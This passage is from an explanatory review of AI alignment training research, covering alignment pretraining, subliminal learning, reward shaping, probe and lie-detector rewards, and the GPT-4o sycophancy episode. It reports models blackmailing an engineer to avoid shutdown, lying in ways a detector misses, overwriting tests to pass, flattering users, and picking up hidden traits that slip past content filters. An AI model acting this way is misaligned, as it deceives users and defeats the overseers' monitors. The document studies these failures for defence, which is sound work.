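The evidence from the real models is less direct. In the model with 25 percent 4chan data, probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average than in the clean model, and more attention heads had unusually accurate probes. Steering also worked better in the models trained on 4chan posts, but the researchers didn't measure the overlap in these models or change it while keeping the data fixed, so the extra text might have helped in some other way.

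Adding toxic data is also a poor choice if developers can't be sure the steering will stay in place. Someone who downloads the weights can leave it out and get a model that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4. There is only weak evidence that the 4chan model is harder to attack, even with strong steering. Adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against it and 46 percent against the clean model, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 200 prompts.

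### Documents about AI

A language model also learns from its training text how AI systems are expected to behave. Much of the text about AI describes it going wrong, in science fiction and in AI safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such text makes a model behave worse when told it is an AI.

Researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary, unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed other intelligent machines negatively, about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, such as stories, news articles and research papers, which made up about 1 percent of the data. In these documents, AI systems faced a difficult choice and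 acted badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions used to test the models, based on material about AI safety. Each question has two options, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. No documents were written for the 1,503 held-out questions, which were based on a textbook.

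They then post-trained all four models the same way, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The results after post-training are for models given the system prompt "You are an AI assistant".

| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
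|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding aligned documents to the training data worked far better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. Doing both helped slightly before post-training but made little difference afterwards. Models trained with the added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

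Filtering can change a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. The filtered model chose misaligned options less often than the unfiltered model, both before and after post-training. Removing 4chan posts also made the base model less toxic. But filtering's effect on a base model may not predict which model will be best after further training or steering.

### Why bad examples seemed to help

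After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the unfiltered model on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that this resembles the 4chan result. Early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

The timing makes this explanation less convincing. The model's misalignment had already fallen sharply early in midtraining (the last 50 billion tokens before post-training), even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The safety examples in post-training were also mostly about misuse and offensive content, not deception or power-seeking, so they didn't directly target the behaviour in the questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so they don't know how much the results vary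 between runs.

Adding the misaligned documents late had the opposite effect. A model trained on them only in midtraining chose misaligned options on 67 percent of the matched questions before post-training and 47 percent afterwards. When the documents were added in a further billion tokens at the end, the rates were 74 and 48 percent. Both models remained worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, so the first result isn't a good reason for developers to add stories about misaligned AI.

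### What the two-option questions measure

A model can score badly on two-option questions without any tendency towards misalignment. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option gets a misalignment score of exactly 50 percent. A model that picked by position on four out of five questions and chose the aligned option on the rest would score 40 percent, which is what the unfiltered model scored on the held-out questions. Position influenced this model more than the others, so some of the fall from 45 to 9 percent could come from a better understanding of the questions. But picking by position can't explain scores well above 50 percent, so the late misaligned documents must have changed what the models chose.

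The misaligned options were also easy for a capable model to identify. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than acting well during a long task, where no one lists the options and the harmful one may not look harmful.

The effect of adding documents also depends on how closely they match the questions. For each matched question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation, took the aligned action and explained why it rejected the alternative. The improvement on held-out questions shows that the model didn't just memorize answers. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same risks, so the held-out questions don't test whether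 the improvement extends to other kinds of behaviour.

Tice and colleagues tried two sets of long fictional stories with virtuous AI characters, which matched the test questions less closely. These did much worse, and the researchers acknowledge that similarity to the questions may be the main reason for their best result. The aligned documents also had little effect on general personality tests and didn't protect the model from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned it on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

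### Do the effects reach new situations?

Anthropic found a similar problem with closely matched data, but also found that some documents helped in situations they didn't describe. In an earlier study, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced misaligned actions across three such tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

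A third dataset showed a user asking for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving a thoughtful answer, with no AI facing temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the same tests as training on 85 million tokens of the closely matched examples, and better on a broader automatic assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on examples close to a test improves the score without making the model much safer elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

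Anthropic also trained models on stories about AIs behaving admirably, together with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Fiction can help, then, even though it did little in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic's models were much more capable than theirs, and its stories explained the characters' reasons, but no experiment has shown which difference matters.

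The advantage of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the effect of added documents can be much more fragile. They trained models to choose ships for trading voyages, a fictional task that the models couldn't have learned from existing text. A model could either maximize profit or follow a charter of seven rules.

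The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent.

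In conversation, the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often. A developer who checked only the model's stated values could not have told the version that usually followed the charter from the one that usually ignored it.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 percent of the time with the charter documents and 19 percent without them. The improvement was smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced documents showing dispatchers following those two rules with general descriptions of dispatchers following them. This is a problem for developers who hope that a written description of good character will cover situations they can't demonstrate.

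The two studies may have reached different results about reinforcement learning because they rewarded different things. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that fitted both the charter and profit, so nothing in the reward favoured the charter. After this training without written reasoning, a smaller model followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often with the documents than without them. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was 34 points. Baines and colleagues caution that they tested published methods and that AI companies may use better ones.

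### Traits that a content filter can't see

All these methods assume that developers can tell from a document's content what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

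The teacher's preference has a hidden influence on which numbers it writes. Filtering out mentions of cats doesn't remove this influence, because the filter only checks visible content. One theory is that the system prompt changes the teacher's activations much as steering does, and that the student learns a similar change in order to reproduce the numbers. This would explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images, where it grew as the student saw more of the teacher's data.

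The effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares students trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3 percent of the time, while one with a rank-1 adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, did so 87 percent of the time. Nief and colleagues had reported a weak effect at both very low and very high ranks, but Feng and colleagues found that this was because the learning rate didn't suit each rank. Training all the weights can still produce the effect, but it requires far more data.

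Developers often use small adapters and penalties for changing the model to prevent side effects from fine-tuning, but here these methods made the side effect stronger. In a related experiment, a stronger KL penalty also increased the transfer of a hidden preference. In the medical advice experiment, by contrast, a KL penalty had helped keep harm within medicine. Feng and colleagues suspect that limits on training favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's general preference is simpler than learning its exact pattern of numbers. If so, a penalty could help or hurt depending on whether the unwanted trait is simpler to learn.

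That related experiment didn't need a teacher to write any data. The researchers took an existing set of paired answers, in which one answer is preferred to the other, and selected pairs with a high value of

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the teacher's probability of an answer, p is the question, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and s is a system prompt that gives the teacher a preference. If the teacher favours r⁺ by 1.0 without the system prompt and by 1.5 with it, then w = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. The signal is in which pairs the selection keeps, so no single pair has to mention the preference, and checking documents one at a time can't detect it.

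Some apparent cases are partly failures of the filter. In another version, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a judge model given the hidden preference removes any answer it flags as hinting at it. The student still picks up the preference, but later studies found subtle traces in the remaining answers that people and other models could often recognize. Most of these experiments transfer harmless preferences, but researchers found in late 2026 that data that passes a safety screen can also make a model misaligned.

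Testing the student can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student on number sequences from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent of its answers about favourite animals. Without a system prompt, the rate was about 13 percent, close to the original 9 percent. Feng and colleagues found that many students named "Qwen", the name of the model, as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in unrelated tasks, such as writing a short story.

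## When can a model be rewarded for a correlate without learning to game it?

A model that learns from fixed documents can only pick up what is already in them, though people may not be able to see all of it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so training can reward answers the developer never imagined. Whether the model acquires the safety property or just a high score depends on which answers get the most reward and which of those it produces during training.

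### A bonus that can't be gamed

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of bonus that provably gives a system no reason to game it. One of the paper's examples of a bonus that was gamed comes from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. If the circle is 10 metres across and each metre of progress earns a point, every lap earns 10 points, and the program can keep circling indefinitely.

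The solution is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the system moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the bicycle gains 10 points on one half of the circle and loses them on the other, so a lap earns nothing.

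More generally, we can add up the discounted bonuses over T steps:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum, every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the developer sets the potential to zero wherever the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the system started and not on anything it did. The bonus therefore changes the total reward of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. The same holds for tasks that never end if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus of this general type changes the best policy in some environments.

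This guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't make a safer policy optimal if it wasn't optimal already. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points when its program passes the tests. Fixing the bug works 40 percent of the time, which earns 4 points on average, while overwriting the tests always works and earns 10. A potential-based bonus for useful steps, such as finding the faulty line, could help the agent learn to fix bugs sooner. But it adds the same total to both strategies, so overwriting the tests still earns 6 points more on average.

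Potential-based reward shaping does even less for a chatbot that gets one score for a whole answer. There are no intermediate steps to reward, so the bonus is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If a developer used an honesty score as the potential and didn't set it to zero at the end, the last term of the sum would reward a high honesty score, and the model could game that reward like any other.

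The theorem is about the optimal policy, and training often stops before reaching it. A bonus that speeds up learning can affect which strategy the model finds first. But to remove the incentive for dishonesty, a developer has to change the relative rewards for honest and dishonest answers, and then the theorem no longer applies.

### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests a reward of this kind. In its setup, a developer relies on cheap annotators who prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie. The developer therefore uses a lie detector and sends any answer it flags to a more careful annotator.

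The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted information the model had been given. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

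They trained the detector, a simple probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, on 5 percent of the examples. They then simulated the annotators' choices with these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

Under the logistic choice rule, annotators pick an undetected lie over the truth about 73 percent of the time. They should pick a detected lie about 12 percent of the time, although the paper gives 5 percent.

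The researchers used these choices to train models in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the existing pairs of answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, eight in this case, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The scores came from a reward model trained on the simulated choices.

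GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector caught over 90 percent of lies, but when it caught fewer than about 70 percent, the models lied in over 85 percent of their answers. With DPO the rate stayed under 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained models show the range:

| Model | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
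| GRPO, weaker detector | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO, stronger detector | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22 percent of the time, often to prompts in which someone was forcing the assistant to lie. DPO modestly reduced that rate to 15 percent, whereas GRPO with the weaker detector raised it to about four times the original rate.

### Exploration, detection and the KL penalty

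These results may seem odd, because the detector made lying unprofitable on average. If it catches a share t of lies, a lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

On average, a lie earns more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if t is below one third. At t = 0.57, a lie earns 0.29 points on average, yet that model lied almost all the time. The formula assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. A model that learns to tell the kinds of lies the detector misses can earn close to 2 points for each.

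The model can learn this through exploration. GRPO scores eight attempts at each question, so the model can learn from small differences between answers that earn 2 and answers that earn −1. DPO uses only one fixed pair of answers per question. Models trained with DPO lied gradually more as the detection rate fell, roughly in line with how often the simulated annotators preferred lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these models mostly learned this overall preference rather than which lies would succeed.

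A better detector lowers the average reward for lying and leaves fewer undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. If the dataset contains 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 95 percent misses 3,000, while one that catches 57 percent misses about 26,000. With a more capable reward model, GRPO needed a detection rate of about 75 percent, instead of 60, to produce honest models. A detection rate that is safe today may therefore not be safe with a reward model that learns more from each example.

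Catching more lies also means flagging more truthful answers. This detector had to flag over 10 percent of truthful answers to catch over 99 percent of lies. In the main experiment, these false alarms only cost money, because a careful annotator corrected them. In a preliminary experiment without the careful annotator, false alarms lowered the reward for truthful answers, and lying began to rise again when the detector caught more than 90 percent of lies.

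The KL penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest. At a detection rate of around 70 percent, a weak penalty (β below 0.05) produced undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers, and strengthening it reduced deception towards zero. At a detection rate of around 90 percent, β made much less difference.

If one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is a lie that would go undetected, and such a lie earns 1 point more than any other answer, then the best model under a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of these lies by e^(1/β). These lies make up about 3 percent of its answers at β = 0.3, 13 percent at β = 0.2 and 96 percent at β = 0.1. A modest reduction in β can turn a mostly honest model into a mostly deceptive one. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models now use lower and lower values of β.

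A penalty can also apply to only part of the text the model processes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied a KL penalty to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt and left its response free to change. On three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating rates of up to 100 percent, this kept the rate under 3 percent, with equal or better accuracy. The idea is that a model learns to cheat partly by changing how it represents the task, and the penalty prevents that change.

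Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and a fixed rule in place of human annotators, so their thresholds probably won't carry over to other settings. Their main finding, that training against a deception detector can lead to either honesty or deception, has some support from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studied a more realistic programming task. Penalizing signs of bad intent in a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk, because the signs can disappear while the bad behaviour continues.

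### Using probes to reward fewer hallucinations

Using a probe's scores to reward a model has also worked well. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (*Features as Rewards*, 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to correct its own false statements. They report that the trained model produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original.

Their system uses two probes to find factual claims in the model's answer and estimate which are false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it in a short response. Further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem. During training, the reward was this estimate multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic, so a response that did badly on any of the three received little reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the examples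 used to train the probes.

The 58 percent is the result for the whole system, in which the model also writes 32 candidate responses to each suspect claim and the probes help choose one. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer makes the model more accurate in the rest of it | 35 |
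| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims already made | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained model keeps only the first part of the reduction. The second part doesn't depend entirely on training, because adding the same monitoring and corrections to the untrained model gave a reduction of about 31 percent. The probes caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of the ones they caught, the model corrected 22 percent, retracted 36 percent and failed to resolve 42 percent.

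The 10-point improvement doesn't seem to come from saying less. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, and a judge comparing their answers preferred the trained model's 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on standard tests were similar, with a 2-point fall on MMLU. The reduction was larger with corrections inserted, but those answers contained about 7 percent fewer claims, so a little of it may come from caution.

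Gemini labelled the training data and also graded the final results. If it wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, the probes could learn to accept it too, and the evaluation wouldn't show the problem. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which makes a large error of this sort less likely. The reason to accept some risk is that scoring 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

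### Comparing what the rewards made profitable

People often suggest running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training can't change the activations it reads, but this doesn't always prevent gaming. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy and credit it with helping to prevent gaming. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, yet some of their models still became overwhelmingly deceptive, so freezing alone can't explain why the results differed.

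The results more likely differ because the two rewards gave models different incentives to deceive. In the lie detector experiment, a successful lie earned 2 points and the truth earned 1, so a model could double its reward by finding lies that went undetected. In the hallucination experiment, a false correction that the probe missed earned no more than a true correction with the same score. The model could also retract a claim it couldn't correct. Honesty could earn nearly the maximum reward and was probably easier to learn than evading the probe.

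Prasad and colleagues pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, which might still have encouraged it to guess and make false corrections. They also say that more training might eventually make gaming the easier option. The two studies used different models, tasks and amounts of training, so comparing them can't prove that the rewards caused the different results.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give an example in which we can calculate how much reward the model gets from cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. The model lost 3 points whenever a monitor flagged cheating.

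Suppose the monitor is right with probability a, its mistakes are random, and the model solves a share s of the problems when it tries. The average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3a

trying: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

The solve rate s was roughly 0.35 when cheating began to spread. At that rate, with a = 0.9, cheating earns a reward of 0.8 and trying earns 1.25. Cheating earns more whenever s is below 2(1 − a), which is 20 percent for this monitor. The model solved about 20 percent of the problems before training, so at first the two strategies earned about the same reward.

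Realistic monitors did worse than this calculation suggests. When the researchers used a probe or another language model as the monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate at the start. Training can exploit errors that follow a pattern but not random ones, so the average reward for cheating is a poor predictor of whether a model will learn to cheat. The researchers conclude that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its accuracy.

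*Steering RL Training*, an earlier blog post from the same project, reported better results. In three runs, penalizing the model with a probe eliminated cheating, although the probe was only 80 percent accurate during training. That probe had learned from examples of the exact loophole, while the basic probe in the later paper had learned from other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the exact loophole and used it in ten runs, it again suppressed cheating. Developers usually won't have examples of a loophole they haven't discovered.

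Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest problems but in only 60 percent of runs on the easiest, where it solved 49 percent before training. Cheating still earned more at that solve rate, 3.5 points compared with about 2 for trying. The model probably earned enough from correct answers that training reinforced solving the problems before it found the loophole. Even when the researchers doubled the length of the runs on easy problems, the model didn't always learn to cheat.

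Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better than weak ones, but with the strongest penalty, 40 percent of runs degenerated until the model produced almost only incorrect answers. No method stopped cheating completely without reducing performance.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Wong and colleagues also trained the model to answer medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with the patient. They call sycophancy a suboptimal strategy, which is true for a model that can answer the questions correctly. But always agreeing earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points on average, so a model that ignored the patient would have to be right nearly three-quarters of the time to do better.

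After the researchers improved the monitors and used easier questions, sycophancy fell by 22 to 23 points, to about the level of a model trained without the bonus for agreeing. The same approach was less reliable on a third task, writing biographies, where the model received more reward for including many facts even if some were false. An improved language-model judge reduced this behavior by 86 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had detected 68 percent of false biographies in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

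A similar problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began reverting to an earlier version on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made sycophancy worse.

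A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that more flattery raises the user-rating score by 2 and lowers the main score by 1. If the developer gives user ratings a weight of w and the main score a weight of 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the reward for flattery from −0.1 to 0.2, so training encourages flattery instead of discouraging it. Neither signal has changed, and both may still correlate with good answers.

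OpenAI's checks mostly missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial wasn't an independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results from users.

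The account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company didn't report the effect of removing each change separately, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings. Still, the case shows that a reward can raise the proxy, user approval, and make the target worse in a widely used product. OpenAI now says it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

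OpenAI later traced ChatGPT's harmless habit of mentioning goblins to another reward. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a signal meant to reward a "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to other personalities through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

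### Rewarding causes of quality

Reward models learn to favor traits like flattery and length because these often appear in the answers that annotators prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that this is hard to avoid when a single score stands for many criteria. Training also tends to make answers longer or more polite before it improves their reasoning, because those are easier ways to raise the score.

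Researchers can separate length from quality by changing one while keeping the other the same. Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, build training data this way. They use a language model to rewrite answers so that one real aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, gets better or worse. They then train the reward model to prefer the better version. They also include pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and label these as ties.

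Labelling an answer and a longer rewrite of it as a tie brings the reward model closer to estimating the effect of changing the length, rather than what long answers are usually like. This works only if the rewrite changes nothing else. If the longer version also explains a difficult step, labelling the pair a tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real improvement.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Chaoqi Wang et al., 2025) instead adds a penalty that pushes the reward model to represent answers of different lengths in statistically similar ways. This doesn't require rewritten answers, but it can remove useful information. If longer answers are better on average because they contain more, a reward model that gives short and long answers similar scores will undervalue the longer ones. Both methods require the developer to know which traits are irrelevant.

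Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such traits before training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones in Dolci, a public dataset of comparisons. These differences in activity predicted which features would become more common after DPO (R² = 0.9). They also predicted that the data would weaken refusals, because some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests. Models trained on it did comply with harmful requests more often.

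The researchers then tried several ways to keep models from learning unwanted traits. One was to subtract a score for the trait from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a heavily formatted answer has a reward of 5 and a formatting score of 2, while a plain answer has a reward of 4 and a formatting score of 0. With λ = 0.25, the formatted answer still has the higher corrected reward, 4.5 to 4. With λ = 1, its corrected reward falls to 3, below the plain answer's 4.

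Subtracting the score and removing the tokens that showed the trait were the two best methods for reducing excessive formatting. Subtracting the score usually had little effect on general ability. But reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emoji, because many of the scores measured formatting in general. Scores from sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the unwanted formatting.

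The method also works in reverse. When the researchers rewarded refusal features, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused more harmful requests, mostly without refusing more harmless ones. It was the only method they tried that did this fairly consistently.

Subtracting sycophancy from the reward barely changed it. Even a very large λ left sycophancy at about its level before DPO, while general ability began to fall. The model was already very sycophantic before DPO, and Dolci contained few clear examples of sycophancy outside physics questions. Subtracting a trait from the reward can stop the reward from strengthening it, but may do little about a trait the model learned earlier.

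These experiments used DPO, which was also the safer algorithm in Cundy and Gleave's study. A model trained with reinforcement learning would have more chances to find answers that score low on the trait but still show it, so good results with DPO don't establish that the correction would also work with reinforcement learning.

### Steering during training

Developers can also steer a model while they train it with rewards. Bhalla and colleagues first tried to strengthen refusal by steering the model as it learned from preferred answers. This worked poorly, and the refusal direction had less effect on the model afterwards. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Some of those answers were refusals of harmful requests, and steering reduced what the model learned from seeing them rejected, by the same logic as preventative steering.

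*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used steering for a different purpose, which was to produce behaviour that a model rarely shows on its own. Suppose a model resists a user's misleading suggestion in only 5 percent of its answers. If it writes five answers to each question, about 77 percent of the groups will contain no answer that resists the suggestion, so those groups can't be used to train the model to prefer such answers.

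In their method, the model writes each answer in a group at a different steering strength, for example from −0.3 to 0.3 along a direction for the desired behaviour. The reward for an answer is

reward = task score + α × steering strength

Training then makes the model more likely to give the high-scoring answers when it isn't steered. Suppose α = 1 and the task score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct answer steered at −0.3 gets a reward of 0.7, while an incorrect answer steered at 0.3 gets 0.3. Among correct answers, the one steered most strongly towards the behaviour gets the highest reward.

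The second term is unusual because the developer chooses the steering strength before the model writes anything. The model can't increase this part of its reward by changing its answer, so there is no detector or judge to fool. The model can still game the task score if that score is flawed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions that came with a misleading suggestion from the user. Qwen3-4B answered 23.6 percent correctly before training and 64.2 percent afterwards, the best result of the methods they compared. They also trained the model to give expert-level explanations. It scored 64.3 for expertise on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 30.6 when an automatic judge rewarded expertise directly. It also answered 75.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 63.5 percent under the direct reward.

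The method still depends on a correlate, because it works as intended only if the steering direction produces the intended behaviour and little else. The suggestions in the test were always wrong, so the test didn't measure how the trained model treats a user who is right. If the direction also made the model more likely to contradict people in general, training would reinforce that too, and accuracy on these questions could still rise.

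## How can a lever be tested before anyone relies on it?

Cancer researchers often have to judge a treatment before they know how long patients will live, so they use a surrogate, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-level test for surrogates. At the patient level, patients who do better on the surrogate should also tend to do better on the outcome. At the trial level, a treatment's effect on the surrogate should predict its effect on the outcome. Patient records are enough to check the first level, but the second requires several randomized trials, each of which gives one estimate of each effect.

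Researchers then fit a line that predicts the effect on the outcome from the effect on the surrogate. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line explains, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the surrogate doesn't help predict those effects.

### One surrogate that passed and one that failed

Disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back, passed at both levels in one type of early breast cancer. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 among patients, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00), although the researchers had left out one outlying trial. Using this surrogate might halve the time a trial takes, because it takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

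Pathological complete response failed the trial-level test. Patients have this response if drugs given before breast cancer surgery leave no detectable invasive cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, progression or death of those without one (hazard ratio 0.44). But across trials, how much a treatment raised the response rate barely predicted how much it delayed relapse (R² 0.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

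Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate can pass the first level and fail the second. Two of them, direct effects and shared causes, can also produce the surrogate paradox. Another is that people react to the surrogate. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, which can cancel the advantage of a drug that produces more complete responses. AI developers might similarly add safeguards to models that score badly on a proxy. Those models could then end up as safe in use as the others, even if the proxy had measured a real difference between them.

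Regulators know that the first level is not enough. *Informed decision-making* quotes guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that "relying solely on patient-level association is not sufficient".

### The same test for a language model

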